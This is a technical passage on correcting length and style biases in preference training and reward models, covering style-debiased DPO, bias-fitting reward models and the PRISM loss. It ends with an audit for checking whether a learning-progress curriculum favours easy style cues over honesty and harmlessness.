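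The table gives accuracy on questions about long stories (QuALITY) and about facts that change over time (AToKE). Both QuALITY runs used the same learning rate, and the figures come from each run's best checkpoint.

| Training after the model studied the texts | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.0% | 73.8% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

A method that corrected only for length reached 57.3% on QuALITY, so other aspects of style seem to have mattered too. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute the improvement to the reversal, because accuracy fell to 55.8% without it. But that run used a higher learning rate, at which the full method reached only 56.6%. Nine runs that filtered pairs without reversing any are better support, because none beat the starting model by more than 0.6 points across various filtering strengths and learning rates.

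The method requires a judge's verdict on every pair, which meant more than 387,000 verdicts for AToKE. With too much training, the model also began to repeat itself until it reached the length limit, and this happened in 14% of answers by the end of the QuALITY run. The tests concern facts, which a judge can check against a text, but it is harder to verify whether two pieces of feedback on a story are equally honest.

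Ordinary preference data doesn't fit the assumption behind the weight, because the longer response wins some pairs and loses others. A curriculum would also stop the pushes from canceling if it changed how often each kind of pair is drawn. With p at 0.33, the weight is 0.49. If the curriculum drew factual pairs 60% of the time, the total push toward the chosen style would be 0.6 − 0.4 · 0.49, or about 0.4, instead of zero. The developer would have to recompute the weight from the shares actually drawn.

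### Reward models that discount style

Changing the loss can discourage a reward model from using features the developer can measure. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* does this for length in three stages. First, a reward model trains as usual and becomes biased. Then a small network learns to predict the reward model's scores from response length alone. Finally, the two alternate training every eight steps, with a penalty in the reward model's loss on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions.

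A network can fit a curved relationship between length and score. Scores rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or dipped slightly, so a fixed penalty per token would have overcorrected long responses.

The table shows how often the reward models ranked new pairs from HH-RLHF correctly.

| Pairs | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | Gemma-2-9B, ordinary | Gemma-2-9B, corrected |
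|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 67.3% |
| Chosen response longer | 80.7% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Rejected response longer | 56.9% | 65.7% | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, while accuracy on pairs that break the length heuristic rose by 9 and 19 points. The reward models then relabeled 8,000 pairs for DPO training. With the corrected labels, the Qwen model's average answer shrank from 254 tokens to 174, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. The extra network adds little compute, but the method handles only length. Lamparth and colleagues found that suppressing length can push a model toward overconfidence instead.

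Ye and colleagues correct for several features at once. The developer supplies a measure of each suspected shortcut, from a simple word count to a language model's rating of tone. Their loss, PRISM, is

−log σ(margin − λ₁K) + λ₂R

where K measures how similar the two responses are in these features, R adds up the squared correlations between the scores and each feature within a batch, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms. K is 1 when the responses match on every feature and approaches 0 when they differ greatly. With λ₁ at 1, a matched pair starts with a weight of 0.73 and a very different pair with 0.5. The loss therefore gives extra weight to pairs like the honesty pair, in which style cannot explain the choice. Ye and colleagues report more accurate reward models on data unlike the training data, and less reliance on shortcuts in the language models trained with them.

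The developer has to name each shortcut in advance, and R penalizes a feature even where it reflects real quality. Both methods also measure correlations within a batch. Graves and colleagues' algorithm fills each batch from a single bucket, so if its responses have similar lengths, a length penalty has little variation to act on. Mixing buckets within a batch would fix this but would make progress on each bucket harder to measure.

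### An audit

Anyone running a learning-progress curriculum on preference data can use four measurements to check whether it favors what is easy to learn over what matters for alignment. The check needs a comparison run with random sampling and the same data, starting model and number of steps, because models also learn shortcuts in ordinary training.

| Measurement | How to take it | Warning sign |
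|---|---|---|
| Sampling share | Each bucket's share of draws, divided by its share of the dataset | Honesty and harm buckets stay well below 1 until training ends |
| Length-heuristic accuracy | How often the longer response is the chosen one among the pairs drawn | It stays above the figure for the whole dataset |
| Margins on ties | Average squared margin on held-out ties that differ in length, format or tone | It grows faster than in the random run |
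| Accuracy on conflict pairs | Share of held-out pairs ranked correctly when the honest or safe response is the plainer one | It ends below the random run's |

The auditor should weight each draw by the learning rate at the time and average length-heuristic accuracy over many batches. In a dataset where the longer response wins 58% of the time, this accuracy typically varies by 4 points for a single batch of 128 pairs and by about 1 point for 2,000 pairs.

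In their work on selecting ties, Moya and colleagues measure reliance on spurious features by the average squared margin on held-out ties. That average also rises when a model's margins grow on all pairs, so the auditor should divide it by the average squared margin on ordinary pairs. Recording which response scores higher would show whether the model has come to favor or penalize length.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for accuracy on conflict pairs, as the bias-fitting results show. The test set should also include pairs in which the honest response is longer, so that a model can't pass by always choosing the shorter one. At accuracies around 60%, detecting a 5-point gap between two runs takes roughly 800 conflict pairs. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

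The feared effect would produce all four warning signs together. Low sampling shares alone are not enough to show it, because a model can improve on a bucket it rarely sees. If tie margins are equally large in both runs, the problem is in the data or the loss rather than the curriculum. If tie margins are small but accuracy on conflict pairs is poor in both runs, the model has probably not learned to judge honesty at all, and better labels or a more capable model would help more than a new schedule.

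If a gap in conflict accuracy opens early and then closes, the curriculum moved on from style in time. If the gap is still there at the end, the auditor can continue both runs with random sampling for the same number of steps. If this closes the gap, the original training probably stopped too soon. A gap that remains suggests that the early emphasis on style did lasting damage.
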